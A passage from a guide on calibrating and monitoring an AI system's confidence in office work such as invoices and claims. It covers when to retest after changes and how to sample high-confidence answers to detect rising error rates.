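The models were small and answered without working through the questions, so larger reasoning models may behave differently. But there is other evidence that this kind of training is less reliable on new subjects. *CALIBER* (2026) found that training models on maths problems improved their calibration on other question sets, but that calibration outside the training data was still difficult.

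#### Retesting on unfamiliar cases

A retest after this kind of training needs cases unlike the training data. Suppose the developer trains an invoice system on last year's invoices from 300 suppliers. Testing it on more invoices from those suppliers would show whether the model has learned where it tends to fail with them, but not what happens when a new supplier prints the total before tax in bold and the model always copies that figure by mistake. The tester should report results separately for suppliers inside and outside the training data. If the system passes only on the familiar suppliers, the office can keep checking invoices from the others.

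This test is still needed when another model predicts the errors, because that model's predictions also have to be compared with checked answers. Using a separate model is a reasonable option, since *Generalized Correctness Models* (Xiao, Patil and colleagues, 2025) found that models generally predicted the correctness of their own answers no better than unrelated models did.

Miao and Ungar tried a different fix, which adjusts a model's internal activity so that its stated confidence matches an internal estimate of its accuracy. On maths problems not used in the fitting, this reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 15–36 points to 3–11 points in three small models. To use this method, the office would need access to the model's internals, and it would need to retest the model on the office's own cases to know whether the improvement carried over.

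### When to retest

The office should decide in advance which changes require a retest, and who has to report them.

| Change | What may be different | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Answers, confidence and how often the system declines | The full model test, and the user trial if people see the answers |
| New prompt | Answers, confidence and how often the system declines | The full model test, after comparing the prompts on the same cases |
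| New data source | Accuracy may fall more than confidence | A random sample from the new source |
| New user group | How often users follow confident errors, and which cases they submit | The user trial, and the model test if the cases differ |
| Larger share of hard cases | The error rate in the high-confidence band | A new random sample of everyday cases |

A new model version needs a retest even if it is more accurate. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) cites evidence that calibration can get worse after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain outputs. If the new version is better calibrated, the old correction can make its confidence figures too low. For example, if the new version's 98% figures were accurate, temperature scaling with T = 1.8 would still lower them to 90%, and the office would check answers it could safely accept.

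Published test results are unlikely to show whether a model is overconfident. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points to model evaluations that cover dozens of benchmarks but don't report calibration. Suppliers can also update a model without changing its name. The office should ask for a fixed version where possible and regularly rerun a small set of saved cases, since a sudden change in the answers or confidence may reveal an update.

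A larger share of hard cases can make a system unsafe without any change to the software. Suppose the error rate in the high-confidence band is 1% on easy cases and 15% on hard ones. If hard cases make up 10% of the band, the band's error rate is 2.4%, below the office's 5% limit. If their share rises to 30%, the error rate becomes 5.2%, and skipping the checks loses money.

A new use may also require a retest if errors have worse consequences, because the error limit is then stricter and the old test may have had too few cases to show that the system meets it.

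### Monitoring the system in service

Some changes will go unnoticed, so the office also needs to check a random sample of the high-confidence answers it would otherwise accept. If it checks only the doubtful answers, it can't find confident errors. In the running example, if errors in the high-confidence band rose from 48 to 100, the office's records of checked cases would look the same.

Complaints are a poor substitute for random checks. A customer will probably object if an insurer wrongly rejects a claim, but is less likely to report an overpayment.

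Suppose the office checks 50 randomly chosen high-confidence answers a week. On average, it will find 6 errors a week if the error rate is 12%, and 1 if the rate is 2%. The number will vary by chance, so the office needs a rule for when to act. If it raises an alarm at 4 or more errors, a system with a 12% error rate will trigger the alarm in about 87% of weeks, and one with a 2% error rate will trigger it in just under 2% of weeks, or about once a year.

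Smaller problems take longer to find. At an error rate of 6%, slightly above the limit, the alarm has about a 35% chance of going off in any one week and an 82% chance of going off at least once in four weeks. The office should also add up the results over several weeks, because 2 or 3 errors every week would never trigger the alarm but would mean an error rate of 4% to 6%.

These checks cost relatively less when there are more cases. In an office with 2,000 high-confidence answers a week, checking 50 of them costs 250. If the error rate is 2%, skipping the other checks saves almost 6,000 a week, far more than the monitoring costs. If the error rate has risen to 12%, each week of delay costs the office almost 14,000. An office with only 100 high-confidence answers a week would have to check half of them to get the same information, or accept taking longer to notice a problem.

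Software should choose the sample at random, and the person checking each case should decide the answer before seeing the system's answer. If the correct answer takes months to emerge, as with a loan, an expert review can give an earlier warning. The office should also track the share of cases in the high-confidence band. A jump from 40% to 55% is a reason to investigate, even before anyone knows how many answers are wrong.

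When the alarm goes off, the office should go back to checking every high-confidence answer while it looks for the cause. The errors found by monitoring can help the developer fix the system, but the retest should use a new random sample.
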